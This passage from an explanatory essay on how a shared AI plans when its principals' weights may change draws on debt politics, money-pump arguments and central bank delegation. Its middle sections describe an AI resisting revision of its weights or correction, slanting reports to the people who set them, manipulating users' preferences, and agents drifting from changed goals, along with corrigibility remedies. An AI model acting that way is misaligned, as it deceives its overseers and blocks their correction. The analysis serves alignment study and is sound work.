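Backward induction can also lead to a much less cooperative plan than the mixed scheme. Suppose the AI can pour so much concrete that nobody can ever convert the dam, and that doing so lowers each principal's payoff by 1, leaving 9 for A and 1 for B. This scores 6.6 at today's weights, just above the mixed scheme, so the sophisticated planner pours the concrete. At the later weights it scores 3.4, worse than anything in the table above. Both principals would have been better off with an ordinary finished dam, since the extra concrete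 serves only to stop the AI itself from converting the dam later.

Governments that expect to lose power have the same incentive. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, trace the idea that political turnover causes time inconsistency to two papers on public debt, Persson and Svensson (1989) and Alesina and Tabellini (1990). In Alesina and Tabellini's model, two parties want to spend public money on different things. The party in office borrows too much because it chooses how to spend the loan and may not be in office to choose what gets cut to repay it.

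The logic carries over to a shared AI with a budget. Suppose A has all the weight this year, and there is an even chance that B will have all of it next year. The AI has 10 units to spend each year and can borrow $d$ against next year's money. Each principal's utility in a year is the square root of what the AI spends on it. At this year's weights, the AI wants to maximise

$$\sqrt{10+d} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{10-d}$$

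which is largest at $d = 6$. The AI spends 16 on A this year and leaves 4 for whoever has the weight next year. A expects a total utility of 4 + 1 = 5, compared with 4.74 without borrowing. B's expected utility falls from 1.58 to 1. If A were certain to keep its weight, the AI would borrow nothing. And if the principals had not yet known which of them would have the weight first, both would have wanted to forbid borrowing, because each would then expect 3.16 instead of 3.

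In Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson's version, governments disagree about how much to spend rather than what to spend money on. A conservative government that wants a small state, and expects a successor who wants a large one, may run a deficit even though it dislikes deficits, because the successor will inherit the debt and have less to spend. A government that favours high spending and expects a conservative successor has an incentive to borrow less, because a successor with little debt to service will spend more.

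The two models therefore disagree about left-wing governments. Alesina and Tabellini's model predicts that any government will borrow more as its defeat becomes more likely, while Persson and Svensson's predicts this only for a government that wants low spending. Per Pettersson-Lidbom tested these predictions with data on Swedish municipalities in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt* (2001). Right-wing local governments accumulated more debt when they were more likely to lose office, and left-wing ones accumulated less, as Persson and Svensson's model predicts. This is evidence about politicians, who have careers and parties to think of, but the incentive in the models does not depend on ambition. It arises whenever a planner scores next year's outcomes with this year's weights.

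### The AI's stake in its own weights

So far the AI has taken the odds of a reweighting as given. If it can influence them, it has a reason to. The sophisticated planner in the valley expects 7.6 if its weights stay the same and 6.5 if they swap, so at its present weights it would give up anything less than 1.1 to prevent the swap. It might slant its reports to the people who set the weights, or do small favours for those who support A.

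Whether an AI has this incentive depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three designs for an agent that can rewrite its own utility function. A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function throughout, but doesn't account for how a changed utility function would change its later choices. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, and correctly predicts what it would do after a change.

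The hedonistic agent has the worst incentives. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. It sets its utility to the maximum of 1 in every situation and no longer has any reason to play chess. They prove that such a change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. In the valley, such an AI would move all the weight to A and build the dam, for a score of 10 instead of 7.6. Moving all the weight to B and making a wetland would also score 10, so the principals' weights would depend on who was easiest to satisfy.

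The ignorant agent is our naive planner. It expects to go on acting as before whether or not its utility function changes, so it has no incentive to change the function or to avoid changing it. It may therefore damage its own goals by accident.

The realistic agent corresponds to the sophisticated planner. Everitt and colleagues prove that if its first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also choose well by its original utility function. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, which is more power than a real system would have. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion about changes to an agent's discounting as well as its utility function, but only for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition.

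A drawback of this stability is that the realistic agent will resist if its designers want to correct a mistake in the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues warn that if its utility function changes as it learns more about what people value, it will also prefer to turn itself into an agent that doesn't learn.

The year of moral study in the valley shows how this can happen. The AI starts with a weight of one half on each theory. If it treats those weights as fixed, it values the dam and the wetland at 6 each and the mixed scheme at 6.5, so it would rather skip or ignore the study. If it treats the same weights as credences about which theory is right, it expects 7.6 from following the study and welcomes it. Designers who want an AI to accept better evidence about values therefore have to make finding the right answer part of its objective from the start.

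### When the AI can change the people

An AI that wants an easier objective can also influence its principals. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an action changes the state of the world, and one fixed reward function scores the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends this model so that an action can also change a person's state of mind, and each state of mind has its own reward function. A plan that is best by one of these functions may be terrible by another.

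In the main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do this, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but if he does become one, he will want it always to do so. The first exposure scores -100 by his present values, and each later one scores +100 by his new values. An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction, judging each step by the values he holds at that step, will convert him whenever it looks more than two steps ahead.

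Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine whether it is wrong. They compare eight objectives a designer might choose and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to be of much use.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Protection against an AI that makes people easier to please |
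| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Any say for the earlier person |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Freedom to change one's mind, and perhaps later happiness |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person would have thought without the AI | Growth that the AI could have helped with |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how his views develop | The same growth, and often nearly all useful action |
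| Myopic reward | The person's, for the next step only | Long plans |
| Privileged reward | One judgment that the designers consider correct | Neutrality about values |
| ParetoUD | Every judgment the person could come to hold, with doing nothing as the minimum standard | Most action when those judgments conflict |

Optimizing for initial reward is the counterpart of resolute planning, and it doesn't always preserve the values it starts from. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry, and will keep pushing him to write it even after he becomes a poet and hates it.

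Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't always solve the problem either. An AI that looks only a few steps ahead can't benefit from slowly changing somebody's mind, but it also overlooks slow damage, as when clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust later. Carroll and colleagues liken recommendation systems trained on engagement to real-time reward, and training a language model on people's ratings of its finished answers to final reward. The latter may help to explain why such models flatter the people who rate them.

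ParetoUD is one of the paper's own proposals. It accepts a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every possible reward function, and no alternative scores higher under some of the functions and lower under none. Applied to the two sets of weights in the valley, with doing nothing worth 0, it rejects the converted dam because the mixed scheme scores higher under both sets, and the dam with the extra concrete because an ordinary finished dam does. It accepts the dam, the wetland and the mixed scheme without choosing among them, which seems about right for a rule that gives no reward function priority. In Bob's case, the same rule accepts only inaction.

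Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should regulate how an AI influences the development of a person's preferences instead of looking for the right snapshot of them. They want this development to stay coherent, free of manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. But someone still has to judge whether a given change meets those conditions, and the AI's influence may itself have produced the person's endorsement.

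### Making an AI indifferent to revision

If a realistic agent resists correction because it expects to lose by it, a designer could pay it for the loss. When a revision happens, the AI receives a bonus equal to the score it would have expected without the revision, minus the score it now expects under the new weights:

$$\text{bonus} = V_{\text{old}} - V_{\text{new}}$$

The AI's total is then the same whether or not its weights are revised, so it has no reason to prevent or cause a revision. This is called utility indifference, and Stuart Armstrong proposed an early version.

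In the valley, a half-built dam is worth 7.6 under the old weights and, once converted, 5.2 under the new ones, so the bonus is 2.4. When the AI decides what to build, starting the dam therefore counts for 7.6 even if the swap is certain. The mixed scheme counts for 6.5, so the AI starts the dam. After the swap it converts the dam without resisting, and A gets 1 and B gets 7. No principal receives the bonus, which exists only in the AI's accounts.

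Indifference thus removes the AI's reason to interfere with its weights by making it behave like the naive planner, so someone else has to anticipate revisions. The developers could check whether a revision is likely before the AI starts a large project, or avoid revisions while such a project is under way.

An indifferent AI also has no reason to maintain the revision mechanism. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), using an AI with a shutdown button. An AI that is indifferent to the button won't stop anyone from pressing it, but it also won't make sure that the button still works or that any new systems it builds have one. Designers can reward the AI for maintaining the button, but then they have to specify exactly what that involves.

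### What language-model agents do when a goal changes

Today's language-model agents get most of their goals from written instructions, so experimenters can change a goal during a task and observe the effect. In *AgentChangeBench*, Rana, Man and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents on 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel, in which a simulated customer switches requests. They counted an agent as recovering from a change if it acknowledged the new request and didn't pass the customer to a human. On their new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old request for several turns.

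Acknowledging a new goal is easier than achieving it. On the new retail tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88% of goal changes, but its overall score for completing the tasks was about 51%, and most of its calls to software tools were redundant. An agent in these conversations also has little to undo when the goal changes.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated share portfolio. The agents' lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held, but they were told to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. Then they had to return to the lasting goal and sell their high-emission shares. The longer the profit phase lasted, the less completely the agents switched back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed its instructions almost perfectly after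 64.

The agents failed to sell old shares more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. This is nearly the opposite of the error made by the AI in the valley, which tears up old work too readily when its weights change. Arike and colleagues suspected that the agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the agents' earlier responses with nonsense sentences, and found that more nonsense led to worse performance afterwards. Filling the same space with one repeated word had much less effect. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

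Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. In a separate test of reversal, an agent maximised profits for 15 steps, and the experimenters then rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately and reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old one, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually switched. Agents almost never mixed the two goals. Menon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents that kept the old goal had missed the change or had decided to follow their own earlier behaviour.

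A model can also inherit a goal from another model. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning resisted pressure to abandon the profit goal when they ran the fund from the beginning. When they took over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, they generally kept drifting. In a version in which GPT-4o mini had spent 32 steps pursuing a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the portfolio within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right shares, but kept the wrong ones they already had. In the valley, this would mean paying for a wetland while leaving a half-built dam in the river. When a long project passes from one model to its successor, new instructions may not be enough to overcome the influence of the record of earlier work.

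How far this generalises is uncertain. When Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment in a hospital setting, where agents prioritised patients in a queue, most models recovered much better. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and each had to choose between two sharply opposed goals rather than adjust a balance between principals. Researchers have also found that models sometimes act to stop retraining from changing their values without being told to.

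Newer tests examine the timing of the change more closely. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) adapts realistic web tasks, such as shopping and managing code, so that a user adds to, revises or withdraws part of a request while the agent is working. *DynaRev* (2026) ties each revision to the agent's progress and makes some depend on what the agent finds. This should help distinguish an agent that ignores a new goal from one with good reason to finish what it has nearly completed.

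Little of this work examines how an agent plans for a change that it knows is coming. The agents in Arike and colleagues' experiment knew about the change, because their first instructions described both phases. But the experimenters made sure each agent ended the profit phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in profit-seeking shares, and scored only what it did afterwards. A sophisticated planner might have avoided buying shares that it would soon have to sell, but it could not do so in this experiment.

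## Whether changing weights can be exploited

If an AI reverses course whenever its weights change, someone could profit by selling it first one course and then the other. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable one by one, but that together leave it with a sure loss. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preferences are irrational, but they disagree about whether the argument works when the preferences change between trades.

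### A pump made of permits

Suppose nobody has started building in the valley, and the AI holds a permit for the wetland, worth 2 to A and 10 to B. A trader holds a permit for the dam and offers to exchange it for the AI's permit, for a fee that costs each principal 1. At weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the AI accepts because its score rises from 4.4 to 6.6. After the weights swap, the trader offers to exchange the permits back for the same fee. The AI accepts again because its score at the new weights rises from 3.4 to 5.6.

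| What the AI holds | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Score at 0.7/0.3 | Score at 0.3/0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland permit | 2 | 10 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Dam permit, one fee paid | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Wetland permit, two fees paid | 0 | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The AI has its old permit back, and each principal has lost 2. If the weights return to 0.7 and 0.3, the trader can repeat the trades.

Permits are easier to reverse than half-built dams. Converting the dam destroyed so much value that the AI would do it only if A's weight fell below about 0.36. Exchanging a permit costs only the fee, so a small swing across the halfway point is enough. If A's weight alternates between 0.55 and 0.45, the favoured project leads by 0.8 in weighted value after each change, and the AI will pay any fee below 0.8 to switch. At a fee of 0.5, ten round trips cost each principal 10, which is as much as the best project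 in the valley is worth to either of them.

A sophisticated planner refuses the first trade because it foresees that it would then accept the second, ending with payoffs of 0 and 8. These score 2.4 at today's weights, while keeping the wetland permit scores 4.4. A resolute planner buys the dam permit and then refuses to give it up, so the trader collects only one fee.

The trader therefore must be able to predict the change of weights, and the AI must neither foresee the second trade nor be bound by a plan. If the change is random, even a planner with foresight may take the first trade. Suppose the trader's first offer is open only this year, and the weights will swap with probability $p$. Accepting is worth $6.6(1-p) + 2.4p = 6.6 - 4.2p$, which is more than 4.4 when $p$ is below about 0.52. At even odds the AI buys the dam permit, and half the time it ends up paying twice, but only because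 it lost a gamble it could have won.

### When foresight doesn't help

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an old example about a dean and a newly hired professor. The professor holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. He prefers contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. He prefers contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, to C, and A to B, because each offers more prestige for slightly less money. The dean charges him $20 for each exchange, from A to C to B and back to A, and the professor ends with his original contract and $60 less.

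A professor who knew the dean's whole scheme would stop at C, because he would see that moving to B leads back to A with less money. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let the professor keep A and leave. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer him B, and if he refuses that too, C. The professor would take C at the last offer, so at the second he is choosing between B and C, and he would take B. At the first, he is therefore choosing between B and keeping A for $20, and he pays the $20 to keep a contract he already had.

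The same trick works on an AI whose weights change. Suppose it starts with the dam permit, worth 10 to A and 2 to B, at weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It correctly predicts that after the weights swap next year, it will accept the trader's offer of the wetland permit for a fee of 1 from each principal. The principals will then get 1 and 9, which scores only 3.4 at today's weights. Today the trader offers, for the same fee, to stamp the dam permit so that nobody can exchange it. That would leave the principals with 9 and 1, for a score of 6.6, so the sophisticated planner pays. If it turned down both offers, they would keep 10 and 2. It would even pay a fee of 4 from each principal, because payoffs of 6 and −2 still score 3.6.

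A naive planner would see no use for the stamp, but the sophisticated planner buys it as protection against its own later choices. It poured extra concrete to entrench the dam for the same reason, though here someone receives the money it spends.

### From a sure loss to irrationality

*Money-Pump Arguments* sets out the premises that lead from a sure loss to a charge of irrationality. In terms of the permits, they are roughly these:

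1. If the AI prefers one permit to another, it will pay at least some small fee to get it.
2. At each date, the AI should choose by looking only at what it can still reach from there. It should also expect to choose rationally later, at least if it has made no irrational choice so far.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something that one could have kept for free.
4. The series of offers is possible.
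5. If a combination of preferences would force an agent into irrational conduct in some possible situation, that combination is irrational in every situation.

The third premise includes the word "knowingly" because Gustafsson requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance. Losing to somebody who knows more need not be a sign of irrationality. If a council official tips off the trader about a reweighting that the AI had no reason to expect, the principals lose just as much, but the AI hasn't reasoned badly.

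Given the fifth premise, it doesn't matter how often such traders turn up. Gustafsson thinks that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in. He doesn't claim that exploiters are common, or that people with cyclic preferences tend to do badly in life.

A resolute planner rejects the second premise, because it lets a past plan count against what it would now prefer. Gustafsson replies that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so nothing else could justify acting against them. A resolute planner might instead change its preferences to match the plan. It would then avoid the loss, but only by giving up the preferences the argument was testing, which suggests that something was wrong with them.

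As it stands, though, the argument doesn't apply to changing weights, because Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each series of offers. The professor's preferences form a cycle at a single moment, whereas the AI's are ordered without a cycle on each date, and the swap only reverses that order.

(An AI that followed majority votes could be in the professor's position even if nobody's weight ever changed. Gustafsson notes that majority preferences can run in a circle, and they did so among the three principals with different discount factors.)

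The argument extends to reweighting only if we also assume that the weights on two different dates form a single combination of preferences. We can then use the fifth premise to evaluate that combination.

### Two people who disagree

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and Sam thinks there is a 30% chance. A bookmaker sells Ruth a ticket for 65p that pays £1 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from Sam for 35p. Ruth values the ticket at 70p and Sam values it at 30p, so both expect to gain. If it rains, the bookmaker collects £1 from Sam and hands it to Ruth. Whatever the weather, he makes 30p at their combined expense.

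Nobody would conclude from this that Ruth or Sam is irrational. In *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), the philosopher David Christensen compared a disagreement between two people to a change in one person's beliefs. A person whose beliefs change predictably from Monday to Tuesday can lose money in the same way, with his Monday self in Ruth's place and his Tuesday self in Sam's. If two people can disagree without either being at fault, it isn't obvious why a person should be at fault when his beliefs differ between two dates. *Should we agree?* (2022), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, notes that a sure-loss argument against one person with incoherent beliefs has the same structure as an argument that any two people must agree about everything.

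Christensen (1996) returned to the subject in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*. He points out that people are often right to distrust the beliefs they expect to have later, for instance if they are going to take a drug or will have forgotten some trivial fact. But he allows that there may be something wrong with a person who endorses, in advance, a bad rule for changing his beliefs. In his example, he is going to dinner with his department, and he thinks there is a 50% chance that the chair has picked a certain Thai restaurant and a 90% chance that he will enjoy the meal if she has. But his rule is that if he learns they are going there, he will lower the second estimate to 80%. A bookmaker who knows the rule can offer him three bets, each of which he considers fair at the time.

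| Bet | They eat elsewhere | Thai, and he enjoys it | Thai, and he doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| On enjoying the meal, at 90%, if they go to the Thai restaurant | 0 | +$10 | −$90 |
| On going to the Thai restaurant, at 50% | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Against enjoying the meal, at 80%, once he knows they are going there | not offered | −$20 | +$80 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

If he regards 80% as the reasonable figure to adopt on learning that they are going to the Thai restaurant, the conflict with his 90% exists before the meal. If he merely expects some quirk of mood to leave him at 80%, there is no such conflict. Christensen is cautious even about the first case, because he finds it hard to say exactly what endorsing a rule involves.

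A sure loss generally points to a conflict in an AI's present views only if the AI endorses the way its weights will be revised. If its weights are credences in moral theories and its considered policy for revising them departs from Bayes' rule, someone could find the fault by examining the AI today. If it only knows that a council vote or a round of retraining is coming, it hasn't endorsed the revision, so the sure loss is not evidence of such a conflict.

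The philosopher Brian Hedden holds the more radical view that rationality concerns what an agent does at a single time, and that an agent cannot choose a sequence of choices. On the first date, the AI can choose to buy the dam permit but not to keep it forever, because that is up to the AI of the second date. On this view, a series of decisions can end badly without anyone having been irrational.

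Gustafsson accepts a principle that makes Hedden's position harder to reject. He argues that if nothing is wrong with an agent's beliefs and preferences, an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice. Otherwise the agent would not have gone wrong at any moment, and a rule against the sequence could not help anyone avoid it.

An AI that knew about the swap and still paid for both exchanges made its mistake when it bought the dam permit. The AI that bought the stamp made no mistake at any point. It paid because it correctly predicted what it would do next year, and by then it had no choice left to make. We could call it irrational only by blaming a combination of weights that it never had at any one time.

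### Theatre tickets and changing selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book-length draft, asks how people should decide when they expect their values to change. He answers that a person should maximise a weighted sum of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, which has the same form as a shared AI's objective. His character Aneri is training for the police, and the job will gradually teach her to value conformity. If she always gives most weight to her present self, her weights change over time. Early in her training she prefers a future with some autonomy at work, and later she prefers one with less.

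Pettigrew accepts that this makes Aneri exploitable, but he points out that anyone whose preference between two options switches, whatever the reason, can be exploited in the same way. In his example, a friend has spare tickets for two musicals this evening, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning you prefer *Hamilton*, so you pay a little for that ticket when you could have had the other for nothing. In the afternoon you change your mind and pay a little more to switch. You have now paid twice to see *In the Heights*, which you could have seen for free. So if exploitability proved irrationality, it would always be irrational to change your preferences.

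His target is an argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed against Derek Parfit. Parfit thought it could be rational to care less about your distant future because you are less closely connected to the person you will be by then. Ahmed observes that these connections don't fade at a constant rate. Much of what is in your mind now will still be there in a minute but gone in an hour. A year from now, an extra hour will make hardly any difference, because whatever fades quickly will already be gone. People who discount their future as these connections fade are like Constantine and Patience, the couple who were impatient about tomorrow and patient about the day after. If they also rank futures in the same way whatever the date, which Ahmed thinks rationality requires, they will reverse their plans, and a trader can profit from it. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's kind of discounting is irrational.

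Pettigrew denies that rationality requires people to rank futures the same way on every date. For example, a woman will remember the day her first child is born, so on that evening she may be much more closely connected to her next-day self than usual. But he concedes that someone whose days were all alike would discount as Parfit allows and could be exploited. So he also denies that being exploitable shows that a person is irrational.

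One of his reasons is that you have no particular grounds for expecting a friend with two tickets and a price for each switch, so the possibility is no more worrying than losing an ordinary bet. (He and Gustafsson disagree here about the fifth premise.) Another is that no fixed preference would serve you better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have avoided paying twice. But if the morning's choice had been final, that preference would have led you to the musical you actually liked less that morning.

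Pettigrew's last reason is the most interesting for a shared AI. Mathematicians have shown that when a person's beliefs at a single time break the laws of probability, some other set of beliefs would earn him more on average, over all the bets he might face, whatever the world turns out to be like. Pettigrew thinks this average, rather than the mere possibility of a sure loss, is a good reason to avoid such beliefs. But calculating the average requires a fixed measure of how well each bet went. A person whose preferences change has no fixed measure, because a choice that looks good to him in the morning may look bad in the afternoon.

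### Principals who pay for every trade

A shared AI's principals can supply the missing measure. In the permit pump, A always wants the dam and B always wants the wetland. Only the AI's weights change, so we can measure how well each principal does on average over the situations the AI might meet.

Suppose that the trader makes both offers half the time and only the first offer the other half. A naive AI that follows its weights delivers 0 and 8 in the first case and 9 and 1 in the second, so each principal averages 4.5. If the AI instead tosses a coin at the start to choose one set of weights and keeps it whatever happens, the principals always end with 9 and 1 under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and with 2 and 10 under weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Each principal then averages 5.5, so both would prefer the coin toss.

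This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Critch and Russell showed that every efficient plan maximises a weighted sum for some pair of starting weights, and that those weights stay fixed when the principals agree about the odds. So if A and B are equally patient and agree about all probabilities, including that of a reweighting, then for any AI whose weights shift, some policy with fixed weights is at least as good for both on average. The fixed-weight policy may have to toss a coin between options with equal scores, as it did here. If the shifting weights ever lead to an outcome that is worse for both than another available one, the fixed-weight policy can do strictly better for at least one of them.

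The defence that different selves made the choices therefore achieves less here than in Pettigrew's case. It may clear the AI of irrationality, since each exchange was right by the weights at the time. But A and B paid for both exchanges, and they remained the same people throughout. They are like Ruth and Sam with a joint bank account, which wouldn't make either's belief about the rain irrational but would give them an obvious reason to talk before either placed a bet. A and B have the same reason to agree on how the AI will handle a change of weights, and a fair complaint against whoever set it up to follow the weights without a rule for such changes.

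Pettigrew also objects that fixed weights would require a person to care as much about his self fifty years away as about his present self, and that the resulting demands would feel alien to him. This objection doesn't apply to the shared AI, because A and B both exist throughout and the AI is neither of them.

The defence regains some force when the principals do change. If a town's residents pay one fee and their grandchildren pay the next, perhaps nobody bears the whole loss. Fixing the weights is also the wrong remedy when they follow evidence about which moral theory is right. In the year-of-study example, following the evidence was worth 7.6, compared with 6.5 for ignoring it.

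### Who gains from the loss

A principal can profit from a reweighting, as an outside trader can. Suppose the weights swap every year, and the AI chooses a project for good as soon as either principal files a request. If A files first, in a year when its weight is 0.7, it gets the dam, worth 10 to A and 2 to B. If B files first, a year later, it gets the wetland, worth 2 to A and 10 to B. Each principal gains 8 if the decision falls in a year when its own weight is higher, so each has a reason to speed up or delay the request. If each spends 2 on this and they have equal chances of success, each expects 6 − 2 = 4, compared with 6.5 from the mixed scheme.

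A principal can use the permits in the same way. After the swap, B can ask the AI to exchange the dam permit for the wetland permit without waiting for a trader's offer. This raises B's payoff from 1 to 8 and lowers A's from 9 to 0. The permit office doesn't need a scheme of its own and charges only its usual fee.

The converted dam is different again, because nobody gained from it. The AI spent the valley's resources on work that it then undid, and this could happen without any trader or principal knowing that the weights would change.

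| Source of the loss | Who profits | Must somebody foresee the change? | Result in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trader | The trader | Yes | 0 and 8, when 2 and 10 was available |
| Principal who times a request | That principal | Yes | 10 and 2, when 6.5 and 6.5 was available |
| Waste | Nobody | No | 1 and 7, when 2 and 10 was available |

An auditor who looks only for outcomes that are worse for both principals will catch the trader and the waste but miss the well-timed request, because a dam delivered to A is as efficient as any other project. To find such a request, the auditor has to compare the dates of requests with the dates of weight changes.

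Waste is probably the most common of these losses, since it can happen without an exploiter. Trying to prevent exploitation can also increase the waste. If the developers keep the date of the next reweighting secret, neither the trader nor the principals can plan around it. But if the AI doesn't know the date either, it will start dams that it would otherwise have known to avoid.

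## Commitment devices and their costs

Keeping the date of a reweighting secret leaves the AI free to change course when the date arrives. A commitment device limits that freedom by preventing or penalizing departures from the plan. Some devices address Strotz's problem, in which the planner's ranking of options changes, and others address Kydland and Prescott's, in which people foresee what the planner will do.

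| Device | What it binds | Who can undo it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The weights, or the AI's action in named cases | Whoever can rewrite the rule | Both, if people expect the rule to last |
| Delegation to an agent with other priorities | Who decides | Whoever appoints the agent | Mainly Kydland and Prescott's |
| Irreversible investment | The physical options | Nobody | Both |
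| Amendment threshold | The weights or the plan, until enough principals agree | The required majority | Mainly Strotz's |
| Amendment delay | The weights, until a notice period ends | Whoever can shorten the notice | Both, for work that fits within the notice |
| Divided resource | Each principal's share | Whoever enforces the shares | Both, for goods that can be split |

### Promises that their author can revise

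A fixed rule is the simplest device. The principals could write down that the AI finishes any dam it begins, or that it never builds levees on the flood plain. If B believes the rule about levees, B leaves the plain empty. But B will ask who can change the rule, and for today's AI systems that is usually the developer.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models, included a pledge to pause until version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic had written the policy and could rewrite it, so nobody who had relied on the pledge could hold the company to it. The revision may still have been consistent in the sense used here, if Anthropic would have planned it from the start for the circumstances it later met, but an outsider can rarely check that.

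The documents that describe how models should behave can be revised in the same way. Anthropic expects to make important changes to Claude's constitution, and OpenAI has published several versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, since 2024. Each company decides on its own amendments, so a principal who starts a long project under one version cannot be sure that the same balance of interests will still apply when the project ends.

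### An agent with the wrong priorities

Principals can also hand a decision to someone who doesn't share their goal. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can sometimes gain by appointing a central banker who puts more weight than society does on steady inflation relative to employment. Inflation falls, but employment swings more when large shocks hit the economy, so the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite weight.

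A small addition to the earlier inflation model reproduces this. Suppose a random shock with variance $\sigma^2$ raises or lowers output after people have agreed their wages, and the banker sees the shock before choosing inflation. Society's weight on output is $\lambda$, but the banker's own weight is $m$. Average inflation is then $mk$, and the banker's response leaves a fraction $1/(1+m)$ of each shock in output. Society's average loss is

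$$\lambda k^2 + m^2k^2 + \sigma^2\,\frac{m^2+\lambda}{(1+m)^2}$$

The second term is the loss from expected inflation, and it shrinks as the banker cares less about output. The third is the loss from shocks, and it is smallest when the banker puts the same weight on output as society does. With $\lambda = 1$, $k = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 4$, the best compromise is a banker whose weight on output is about 0.31.

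| Arrangement | Average inflation | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Free banker with society's priorities | 2% | 10 |
| Inflation fixed at zero whatever happens | 0% | 8 |
| Free banker with a weight of 0.31 on output | 0.62% | 6.9 |
| Binding plan with a response to every shock | 0% | 6 |

The rigid rule is better than leaving a like-minded banker free, but worse than appointing a suitably strict one. A different instruction does better still. *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* leaves the banker's weights alone and lowers the inflation target by the size of the expected bias. A bank told to aim at −2% in this example would deliver 0% on average, respond to shocks as society wishes, and reach the loss of 6. (The result assumes that the effects of a shock on employment don't persist.)

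The principals of a shared AI could use the same device on the flood plain. An AI that gives B a weight of 0.3 refuses to build the levees, and refusing them raises the score at equal weights from −1 to 0. But the same AI also chooses the dam for the valley, worth 6 at equal weights, over the mixed scheme, worth 6.5. The combined score at equal weights still rises by 0.5, but B ends up 5 units worse off and A 6 units better off. Delegating only the levee decision would be fairer.

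Delegation is less effective against reweighting. If the principal with the most weight can replace the agent at any time, it can change the weights by doing so.

### What independence did for inflation

Central banks are the best-documented case of delegation. Alesina and Summers (1993) compared sixteen rich countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* and found that politically controlled banks were more likely to produce high and variable inflation. Political control made little visible difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. In *The Effects of Central Bank Independence and Inflation Targeting On Macroeconomic Performance*, Parkin studied 26 advanced economies between 1980 and 2011 and found that inflation fell and became steadier after a central bank became more independent, with no effect on output or unemployment. Adopting an inflation target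 worked better because it also made growth steadier.

The benefits seem to arrive slowly. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, estimate that greater central bank independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. Romelli (2025) studied reforms in 155 countries between 1972 and 2023 and found that larger ones took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline. They also worked better in countries that had never reversed an earlier reform, as one would expect if people judge a commitment by whether the last one held.

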